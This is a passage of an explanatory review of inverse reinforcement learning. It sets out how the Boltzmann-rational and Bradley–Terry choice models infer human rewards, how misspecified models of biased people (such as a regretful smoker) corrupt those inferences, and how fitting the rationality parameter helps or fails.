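# Inferring what people want from what they do when their choices are biased, impulsive or ill-informed

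## The standard method and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each situation and action a number representing how much the person values it. IRL is the inverse of reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

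Such a function has several uses. Some tasks are hard to specify in writing, and nobody knows quite what reward would get a robot to scramble an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat this example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the machine-learning work and the older, related work in economics. Economists want to predict how people would respond to a tax that no government has tried. And any service that picks posts, films or jobs for someone is guessing what that person values from their past choices.

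The standard method's assumption that people choose optimally causes trouble. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

To apply IRL to the smoker, a modeller first describes the situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice made of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. The state might record whether there is a packet in the house, how strong the craving is and how healthy the lungs are. The actions are to smoke or to abstain. The chances of moving between states describe how a cigarette today affects tomorrow's craving and the risk of illness. A policy is a rule that gives the action the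 person takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The modeller usually knows the states, the actions and the chances of moving between states, and has a record of what the person did in the states they encountered, but doesn't know the reward function.

The method relies most on the value of an action, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. This is the reward the action brings now plus the reward the person can expect later if they choose as well as possible from then on. Later rewards are usually discounted somewhat. For example, the value of smoking tonight includes the effect of a cough next winter.

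### The choice formula

The simplest assumption linking values to choices is that a person always takes the action with the highest value. Each observed action then rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better. This method fails as soon as the person chooses inconsistently. Suppose the smoker abstains one day in ten, in what the model counts as the same state. Smoking must then be at least as good as abstaining, and vice versa, so the only remaining reward functions are those that make the two exactly equal.

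The standard repair is to let the person err. A Boltzmann-rational person (also called noisily rational) chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times β:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in state s. The number β is the rationality level. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, the person becomes the perfect chooser described in the last paragraph. If two options differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap in value, so a careful person with a mild preference can behave identically to a careless person with a strong one.

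Bayes' rule turns the formula round. The modeller starts with a prior P(r), a spread of belief over candidate reward functions r. For each candidate the modeller works out the values, reads off how probable the observed choices would have been, and multiplies:

P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

Ramachandran and Amir were the first to use this likelihood in IRL, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that the person's policy never changes, which lets them multiply the probabilities of each day's choices together as if the choices were independent. They tested the method on simulated agents with known rewards. One agent had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and another planned over a slightly too short horizon. In both cases the estimates were closer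 to the true reward than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This was a fairly easy test, since neither agent was strongly and persistently drawn to the wrong action. The method is still used nearly two decades later. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same likelihood, there labelled the "standard" model, and focuses on better ways of approximating the answer.

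The formula can apply even when the options aren't laid out in front of the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that it covers many kinds of behaviour from which researchers had tried to learn rewards. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over letting it carry on, and someone who pushes a robot arm aside has chosen that push over all the other pushes available. Using one formula for all these behaviours is convenient, but any error in its assumptions about people affects what is inferred from every one of them.

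With only two options, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, usually written with β set to 1. It is the form that matters most for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. An algorithm fits a reward function to many thousands of these picks, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats Bradley–Terry as the foundation of these methods, and several newer methods still use it even though they skip the separate reward function. Bradley–Terry depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change its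 predictions.

### Where the formula came from

The Boltzmann choice rule appeared first in psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived a choice rule from the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) start from this condition, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, as the one that characterises Luce's model. Under the rule, each option has a strength, and people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. If each strength is written as the exponential of β times the option's value, the rule becomes the Boltzmann formula.

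The condition is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes on nine of every ten visits to the corner shop, and the shop then adds a second, identical brand. The formula keeps the odds of each brand against buying nothing at 9 to 1, so the chance of buying nothing falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19, although nothing the smoker cares about has changed. Checking whether a real person obeys the rule is also laborious. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that Luce's own characterisation needs data on every possible menu, which most experiments cannot collect.

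Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. Daniel McFadden in 1973, for single choices, and John Rust in 1987, for sequences of choices, described people who make no mistakes. In their models, each option has some extra value that the person feels and the economist cannot see. If these hidden values follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, a perfect maximiser's choices look exactly like those of a Boltzmann-rational chooser. The smoker's tenth day, the one without a cigarette, can therefore be read either as a slip or as a choice made for a hidden reason, such as a sore throat. Neither reading allows for the possibility that smoking on the other nine days was the mistake.

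The best-known derivation in machine learning comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used noisy GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in twelve weeks. Earlier methods looked for a reward function that made the observed routes both optimal and clearly better than any alternative, but when drivers are imperfect, often no such function exists. Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for the probability distribution over routes that matches the drivers' average totals of certain features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and otherwise assumes as little as possible, which means it has maximum entropy. In that distribution, each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

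This applies the exponential to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir applied it to single actions, and the two can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first turn. Choosing turn by turn gives the route with its own first turn a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while choosing among whole routes gives each a third.

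On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route matched the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. By 2022, a descendant of the method was the most popular formulation of IRL (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In 2024, a team working with Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

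There were good reasons to adopt the formula. It still works when people make mistakes, whereas the perfect-choice version fails at the first one. It is smooth, which makes it easy to fit, and it has one parameter for human fallibility. Ramachandran and Amir say they chose the exponential form because it satisfies their assumptions and is "easy to reason with".

Jeon and colleagues offer a more principled defence. They consider a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. If the modeller knows only that average shortfall, the description that assumes the least else about the person is Boltzmann-rational, with a larger shortfall giving a lower β. The argument is reasonable for someone whose errors lean in no particular direction. But a modeller who knows that a person errs towards cigarettes knows more than the average shortfall,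 and the argument no longer leads to the same formula.

### The smoker in numbers

Suppose the record shows smoking on 9 days in 10. Dividing the formula for smoking by the formula for abstaining cancels the sum and leaves

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β × (Q(smoke) − Q(abstain)))

The left side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Taking logarithms shows that β times the gap in value equals ln 9, about 2.2, so the inferred gap is 2.2 / β in favour of smoking. The gap is 2.2 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 4, in units that mean nothing by themselves. Smoking has the higher inferred value for any positive β.

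This answer is worse than it first appears, because Q includes later consequences as well as that evening's. The modeller has to conclude that, for this person, cigarettes are worth the cough, the expense and the risk of cancer. An assistant built on that conclusion would keep the house stocked with cigarettes.

More data do not help. Compare the 2.2 answer with the hypothesis that the smoker is indifferent and smokes with probability one half. Ten days with nine cigarettes have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, about 0.039, under the first and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, under the second, which makes odds of 40 to 1. Any reward function that favours abstaining fits worse than indifference does. And since the days multiply, so do the odds:

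| Days observed | Days smoked | Odds for the 2.2 answer over indifference | 95% range for β × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 40 to 1 | 0.1 to 4.3 |
| 30 | 27 | 62,000 to 1 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| 100 | 90 | about 10¹⁶ to 1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 10¹⁶⁰ to 1 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

(The ranges use the normal approximation, which is rough at ten days.) A modeller who started with odds of a million to one against this answer would favour it within six weeks. If the smoker in fact values quitting more, a longer record only makes the modeller more confident in the wrong answer.

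### What has to be true of the person

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the smoker correctly only if several assumptions about people hold. Different kinds of behaviour violate different assumptions, so it helps to consider each one separately.

The standard method assumes that errors are random. In the formula, the chance of a bad choice depends only on β and on how much worse the bad option is. The wording of a question and the time of day make no difference, and one error does not help predict the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that a fixed β amounts to uniform noise, while real biases are systematic and vary with context. One of their examples is a physician who sees asthma in a patient's notes, fixes on it, and gives too little weight to later signs of heart failure. Because something in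 the notes caused the error, other physicians who read them are liable to lean the same way, and averaging their judgments will not remove it.

The standard model also assumes that, for any β above zero, a person is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. The Linda problem, a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Horter and colleagues use, is a counterexample. People read that Linda is outspoken and was active against discrimination as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers would give the wrong one the higher reward. The smoker who would rather have quit also usually chooses the worse option, but because of temptation rather than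 a reasoning error.

The method also assumes that the person knows the true probabilities of moving between states, because the values in the formula are calculated from them. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. In professional tennis, the reward is hardly in doubt, since players want to win. Yet Rawat and Rust cite evidence that professionals serve suboptimally because they have mistaken beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. An analyst who assumed those beliefs were correct and tried to infer the reward could easily conclude that the players liked serving to one side of the court. Similarly, a smoker who thinks a few cigarettes a day do no harm will seem to put little value on health.

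The standard method also assumes that people plan over the whole future. Q counts everything that follows from an action, on the assumption that the person will choose as well as possible at each later step. A chess player who takes a pawn and loses the queen six moves later did not want to lose the queen, but a modeller who assumes full planning has to treat the loss either as something the player foresaw and accepted or as noise. Rawat and Rust make the related point that if the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, people evidently aren't perfect optimisers, and that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan within limits. Besides being short-sighted, people can violate the assumption by planning well and then reversing the plan when the moment comes. They do this under hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward rises steeply just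 before it arrives.

Last, the method assumes that the reward is stable. Multiplying the probabilities of each day's choices together treats the whole record as coming from one unchanging policy that pursues one reward function. But hunger, craving and pain, which the economist George Loewenstein called visceral factors, change how much a person wants something from one hour to the next. If the model leaves these factors out of the state, the inferred reward is an average over moods that may not describe the person in any of them.

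A person's policy can also change while their reward stays the same. Someone in their first week at a new canteen tries dishes to find out which are good, and a modeller who treats those choices as preferences will get the preferences wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed a policy fixed over time, even when it was designed to model human suboptimality.

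RLHF usually fits a single reward function to the choices of many annotators. Raheja and Pochhi describe two ways this goes wrong. First, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality of the response decides each comparison. No reward function can represent such a cycle. Second, annotators have different tastes, and a researcher can't identify the mixture of tastes from pairwise choices alone. Identifying it requires the same annotator to rank at least three responses.

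## How much damage a wrong model of the person does

Every model of how people choose differs somewhat from how they really choose, a mismatch called misspecification. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function, modellers can tolerate them and improve their models over time. But if small errors in the model can make the reward function badly wrong, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an unsafe way to learn what people want. Published results support both possibilities, partly because researchers have measured the damage in different ways.

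### Three yardsticks

Predictive accuracy is how well the fitted model forecasts what the person does next. It is the easiest measure to use with real people because it needs only a record of their behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues used it when they reported a 79% match with taxi drivers' routes.

Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for the true reward. The policy is usually one that a machine has built by maximising the inferred reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use a strict version, the worst regret over a set of environments that differ in the effects of actions, because a reward function is most useful when it still works in a new environment.

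The remaining measure of damage is the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why adding up the squared differences between the two functions' rewards is misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes no decision but makes this distance enormous. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for smoking are almost the same number, yet maximising them leads to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure called STARC, which removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect how policies rank, scales what is left to a standard size, and takes half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in reverse, and near 0.5 for almost all pairs of reward functions. A small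 STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret in the environment for which it is calculated.

A model can predict a person's behaviour very well and still be badly wrong about what they want. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person takes every available action at least occasionally, some reward function makes that behaviour exactly Boltzmann-rational. The standard model, which assumes Boltzmann rationality, can therefore fit the behaviour perfectly however the person really chooses, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

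For the smoker who lights up nine evenings in ten, the fitted model correctly gives smoking a 90% probability. If abstaining is really better for this person by 1 unit an evening, including later health effects, the smoker loses an average of 0.9 units an evening when choosing alone. An assistant that maximises the inferred reward does worse, because it provides a cigarette every evening and so loses the full 1 unit. If that one choice is the whole problem, the STARC distance is also 1, the maximum. The error matters a lot to someone who wants to help the smoker, though not to someone who only wants a machine to copy the smoker's behaviour.

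### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

Calculating regret or reward distance requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for a real person. Asking people doesn't settle it, because experimenters need assumptions about people's biases to interpret the answers. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose rewards they had set themselves.

They started from the Bellman update, the standard recipe for working out how good each state is:

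V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, P gives their chances, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Repeating the update until the values settle gives a perfect planner. Chan and colleagues produced eight biases by altering one part of the recipe at a time:

| Part altered | Bias | What the simulated person does |
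|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks worse actions |
| Chances of what comes next | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Chances of what comes next | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Size of the reward | Prospect bias | Feels big gains and losses less than in proportion, and weighs losses differently from gains |
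| Adding up over time | Extremal | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Discount factor | Myopic discount | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Number of updates | Myopic value iteration | Plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the rest |
| Form of the discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future mildly |

The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions each. After seeing up to 30 steps of behaviour, the modeller used Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to 64 candidate reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, minus the logarithm of the final probability the modeller gave the true reward. A modeller who is certain and right scores 0, while one who learns nothing and spreads belief evenly over the 64 candidates scores ln 64, about 4.2.

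When the modeller treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the log loss rose so much that it could be better to skip the inference and keep the prior. Using the wrong model did harm that was far larger than the differences between biases under the right model.

Looking at evidence can be worse than ignoring it, as an invented example illustrates. An office worker passes a bakery on the way to a restaurant ten minutes away. The restaurant meal is worth 4 to her, and if she buys a bun she skips the meal. The modeller knows this and thinks the bun is equally likely to be worth −1, 1 or 5. It is actually worth 1, but she buys it because she considers only the next minute.

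A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who took the whole walk into account would buy the bun with probability 0.007 if it were worth −1, 0.047 if it were worth 1, and 0.731 if it were worth 5. After seeing the person buy one bun, a modeller who uses this model lowers the probability of the true value, 1, from 33% to 6% and raises the probability of 5 to 93%. The log loss rises from 1.1 to 2.8. After five days of purchases, the modeller's odds for 5 over the true value are about 870,000 to 1.

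Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, a modeller who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a modeller who confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. In the bakery example, a modeller who thought the worker looked two minutes ahead instead of one would draw all the right conclusions.

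### What a bias can reveal

The worker's bias can even help the modeller. Suppose the modeller knows everything except whether the bun is worth −1 or 1. A perfect planner would walk past the bakery in both cases, because the meal is worth more, so even a year of observation wouldn't show which value is right. The short-sighted worker buys the bun only if it is worth 1, so a modeller who knows she is short-sighted can tell after one day. The bias doesn't help with every question, because she buys the bun whether it is worth 1 or 5, while a perfect planner would act differently in those two cases.

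Chan and colleagues measure how much a way of choosing reveals with mutual information:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

Here θ labels the reward function, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is how much knowing the policy reduces the modeller's uncertainty about the reward. It is also the largest average improvement on the prior's log loss that any inference method can achieve. If the bun's reward is equally likely to be −1 or 1, H(θ) is ln 2, about 0.69. Knowing the perfect planner's policy removes none of this uncertainty, while knowing the short-sighted worker's policy removes all of it.

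In the random environments, given enough data, a correctly modelled biased person sometimes revealed more about what they wanted than a correctly modelled perfect planner did. This happened for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias, and optimism helped most. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones. The results were similar in a five-by-five grid of ice, holes and rewards.

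Choices with ordinary random noise can also reveal more about what a person wants than perfect choices do. In a proof by Chan and colleagues, one action has reward θ, a whole number from 1 upwards, and the other has reward 0. A perfect chooser always takes the rewarded action, so the behaviour is the same for every θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which at β = 1 is 73%, 88% and 95% for θ = 1, 2 and 3. Each θ gives a different probability, so the mutual information between θ and the behaviour is as high as it can be.

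The result is correct but rests on two generous assumptions. It assumes the policy is known exactly, but distinguishing θ = 9 from θ = 10 requires distinguishing a rate of about one mistake in 8,000 choices from about one in 22,000. It also assumes β is known, although behaviour depends only on β times θ.

Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver who wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The modeller had to infer which of four possible values described how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four values produced much the same merge, and the modeller gained 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. The gain rose to 0.56 when the driver planned five steps ahead and 0.70 with three steps, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake.

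A second inference method, which searches for the single best-fitting reward, also came closer to the true reward when the driver was more short-sighted. On a scale where 1 means the estimated and true reward weights point in the same direction, the estimates scored 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for horizons of three, five and seven steps. Driving by these estimates earned 94%, 98% and 86% of the best possible return, so the closest estimate did not give the best driving. The method had some help, since the search began at the true weights and the modeller knew the driver's horizon.

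The driving test also confirmed that wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise makes inferences about what a person wants much worse. A person's bias can improve those inferences only if whoever is making them knows what the bias is.

### When the model is nearly right

Many of the simulated biases were strong, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a model that is almost right gives a reward that is almost right. They measured error in the model by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of an action to the assumed one, averaged over the actions the person really takes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. They measured error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They did not use regret because some environments magnify tiny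 differences between two reward functions, so regret can't be bounded without knowing where someone will use the inferred reward.

Their first result is that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person chooses any number between 0 and 1, and low numbers give high reward when a parameter θ is near 0, while high numbers do when θ is near 1. The modeller assumes Boltzmann noise, which describes the person correctly except when θ is below 0.001. The person is then far more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be narrow enough to make the KL divergence between the model and the person's actual behaviour arbitrarily small. Yet when this person chooses 1, the modeller infers that θ is near 1, when it is near 0.

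Hong and colleagues proved that such a case exists for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, with a reward error more than half the largest possible. They also argue that it is unlikely to happen, which seems right. The quirk would have to affect exactly the actions that the modeller happened to record but not very similar ones, and real habits affect both.

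Their good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If both the true and the assumed policies satisfy the condition, then on average

squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

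The KL divergence here is an average over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the inferred reward.

The condition can fail in ordinary-looking problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown that the condition holds under typical circumstances.

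The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that, for a mistaken belief about what actions lead to, the KL divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times the error in the transition probabilities. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, that is 75,000 times the error. For an error of 0.01, the bound is therefore 750, which is too large to be reassuring in practice.

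The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In three gridworlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and the modeller had to infer what the goal was worth. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction, and others discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, small divergences in behaviour produced small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The modeller had to infer where the pad was, and the simulated players either misjudged their thrusters or were still learning the game.

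Hong and colleagues then collected play from ten people. These players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a modeller who assumed they were near-perfect players would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into a near-optimal model of the player, the error in the pad's inferred position shrank.

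This is the best evidence from their experiments, since nobody designed the players' errors. But mixing in the right answer moves the model straight towards the truth, whereas a real improvement in a model of people may correct one bias and leave another untouched, a case the experiment doesn't test.

### Which mismatches the Boltzmann model survives

Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold whatever the true reward is. In the 2022 paper they assumed unlimited data and set two standards. The weaker one is that the inferred and true reward functions have the same best policies. The stronger is that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy turns out to be unavailable. For the Boltzmann model, their theorems give these answers:

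| How the person differs from the model | Same best policies guaranteed? | Same ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| A different β | Yes | Yes |
| Noise of another shape, with the best action still the most common | Yes | No |
| A worse action is the most common | No | No |
| A different discount factor | No | No |
| Different beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

A wrong β does no damage here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. If the person's β is 2 and the modeller assumes 1, every inferred reward is twice its true size, which doesn't change the ranking. This holds only if β is the same in every state. Modellers usually fit β to decide how much weight each choice deserves as evidence.

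The Boltzmann model also tolerates noise that doesn't follow its exponential formula, as long as the person takes the best action in each state more often than any other. This is an advantage over assuming perfect choice, which fails under any mismatch. But this tolerance doesn't help with the smoker, whose most common action is the worse one.

A modeller who assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a badly wrong reward function. Suppose a cigarette gives someone a reward of 900 tonight and a cough with a reward of −1,000 tomorrow. If their discount factor is 0.9, the two cancel, and they act exactly like someone who cares about neither the cigarette nor the cough. A modeller who assumes a factor of 0.95 must therefore infer the same reward function for both people. But at 0.95, the cigarette and cough together are worth 900 − 950 = −50 to the first person and 0 to the second, so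 the inferred function must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Even if the modeller assumed 0.901, rewards 50 times larger would produce the same error.

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, though they had presumed in 2022 that it would. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, about as far as an unrelated reward function would be. They left open whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting.

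They proved the same for beliefs about what actions lead to. In their example, a person moving around a grid thinks it is slippery and that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function might give 1 for each movement, and another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both make this person step to the right. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first rewards a step to the right and the second punishes it. A modeller who believes that the grid isn't slippery cannot tell from this person's behaviour which of the two is true.

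Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. At β = 1, a person who prefers smoking by 0.01 smokes 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers abstaining by 0.01 smokes 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is nearly identical, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. Skalse and Abate proved that excluding small reward functions like these doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that have almost no effect on which policy is better.

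Some of the difficulty remains even when the model of the person is exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward is used in the environment where it was learned. In a new environment, these reward functions can lead to different choices.

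### Why the results disagree

Hong and colleagues found that a slightly wrong discount factor did little harm, while Skalse and Abate proved that it can do great harm. Both results are correct. One of Skalse and Abate's guarantees fails if the modeller would confuse even one pair of reward functions, whereas Hong and colleagues' positive bound concerns the average error at the true reward and assumes that only one reward function fits best.

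The more important difference is how much the modeller already knew. In the gridworlds of Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was the value of the goal. A modeller who knows everything else about the reward can't add a pleasure worth 900 and a cough worth −1,000, so the damaging counterexamples can't arise. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can have this effect. If only one transition carries any reward, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the restriction only helps if the true reward satisfies it. This is easy to ensure for a landing pad but much harder for someone's diet or working life, because nobody can list in advance everything the person might care about.

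Chan and colleagues' findings fit with both. When their models had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, the results resembled the mild errors that Hong and colleagues saw. Their worst results came from models with the wrong type of bias, and the smoker's case is closer to these. If abstaining is better by 1, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 smokes 27% of the time. Someone who smokes 30% of the time has a KL divergence from that model of about 0.002. The smoker, who smokes 90% of the time, has a divergence of 0.89, some 370 times as large. Even where Hong and colleagues' bound applies, it allows a correspondingly larger error in the reward.

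Recent work has made more progress on ambiguity than on bias. Villin and colleagues build on findings that watching someone in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. Their method selects which environments to observe, and in their tests it needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed to learn equally transferable rewards. The guarantees assume a demonstrator who is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. For anyone else, they hold with an additional error proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal, and the smoker falls far short.

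## Treating mistakes as noise and fitting the noise level

The simplest correction is to keep the Boltzmann model but measure β instead of assuming it. Most earlier work either left β out, which is the same as setting it to 1, or chose its value by rule of thumb. A modeller who finds that someone chooses carelessly can at least give each of that person's choices less weight.

### Separating β from the size of the reward

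Choices alone do not reveal β, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the gap in value. Travel economists have the same problem, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, notes that analysts must fix the scale by convention before they can interpret the numbers. With unlimited data from one person, the value chosen for β doesn't affect how policies rank. It matters when data are scarce, or when the modeller combines choices from different people or combines different kinds of feedback, because β then determines how much each choice counts.

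A calibration task solves the problem by using known rewards. The modeller asks someone to play a game with a fixed scoring system, records the choices, and picks the β that makes those choices most probable. Suppose one of two routes earns 2 more points than the other and the player takes it 88 times in 100. Then β × 2 = ln(88/12) ≈ 2, so β is about 1. If the same person later picks tea over coffee 73 times in 100, β times the difference in reward is ln(73/27) ≈ 1, so tea is worth about 1 point more than coffee. This works only if the person chooses drinks as carefully as routes in the game.

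Skalse and Abate prove that, even when β is known, complete data on a Boltzmann-rational person determine only how far each action falls short of the best one in the same state.

Data from several people can partly replace calibration. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) showed that if trainers share the same reward function, their choices reveal the ratios between their β values. For example, if one trainer picks the better of two answers 95% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the first trainer's β is about three times the second's, however much better that answer is.

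Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the reward function together with a β that depends on facts about the rater, such as age. They fix one part of the formula for β in advance, because otherwise they could not use the data to distinguish β from differences in reward.

Such estimates of β can reflect more than carelessness. Hess and Train (2017) showed that when a model assumes people's choices are correlated only because their β values differ, the estimated β also reflects every other source of correlation. An annotator with unusual tastes could therefore get a low β despite choosing carefully.

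### Does measuring β help?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with simulated people who crossed a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal. Each tile was one of four colours, and the reward function gave each colour a value. The modeller considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, all scaled to the same size. The simulated people gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot.

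For calibration, the modeller saw five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. The modeller then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces. Ghosal and colleagues compared three conditions. The modeller assumed β = 1 in the default condition, used the β found in calibration in the fitted condition, and knew exactly how the simulated person chose in the oracle condition. They measured regret on a scale where 0 matches the best policy and 1 matches acting at random.

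When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted condition did about as well as the oracle, and much better than the default if the people were very noisy. A harder test gave the simulated people systematic biases by altering how they planned, much as Chan and colleagues had done. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who cared mainly about the best moment of a path, but regret often stayed well above the oracle's. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the gap between fitted and oracle could be chance.

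Fitting β did not help with optimism, in which people overrate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimistic person varied between reward functions, so a value found in calibration did not transfer well. With very strong optimism or pessimism, no reward function made the Boltzmann model fit. With extreme short-sightedness, the model fitted the behaviour closely and β was stable, but nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted equally well, so the modeller could not tell which was right.

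### Why overestimating β does the most harm

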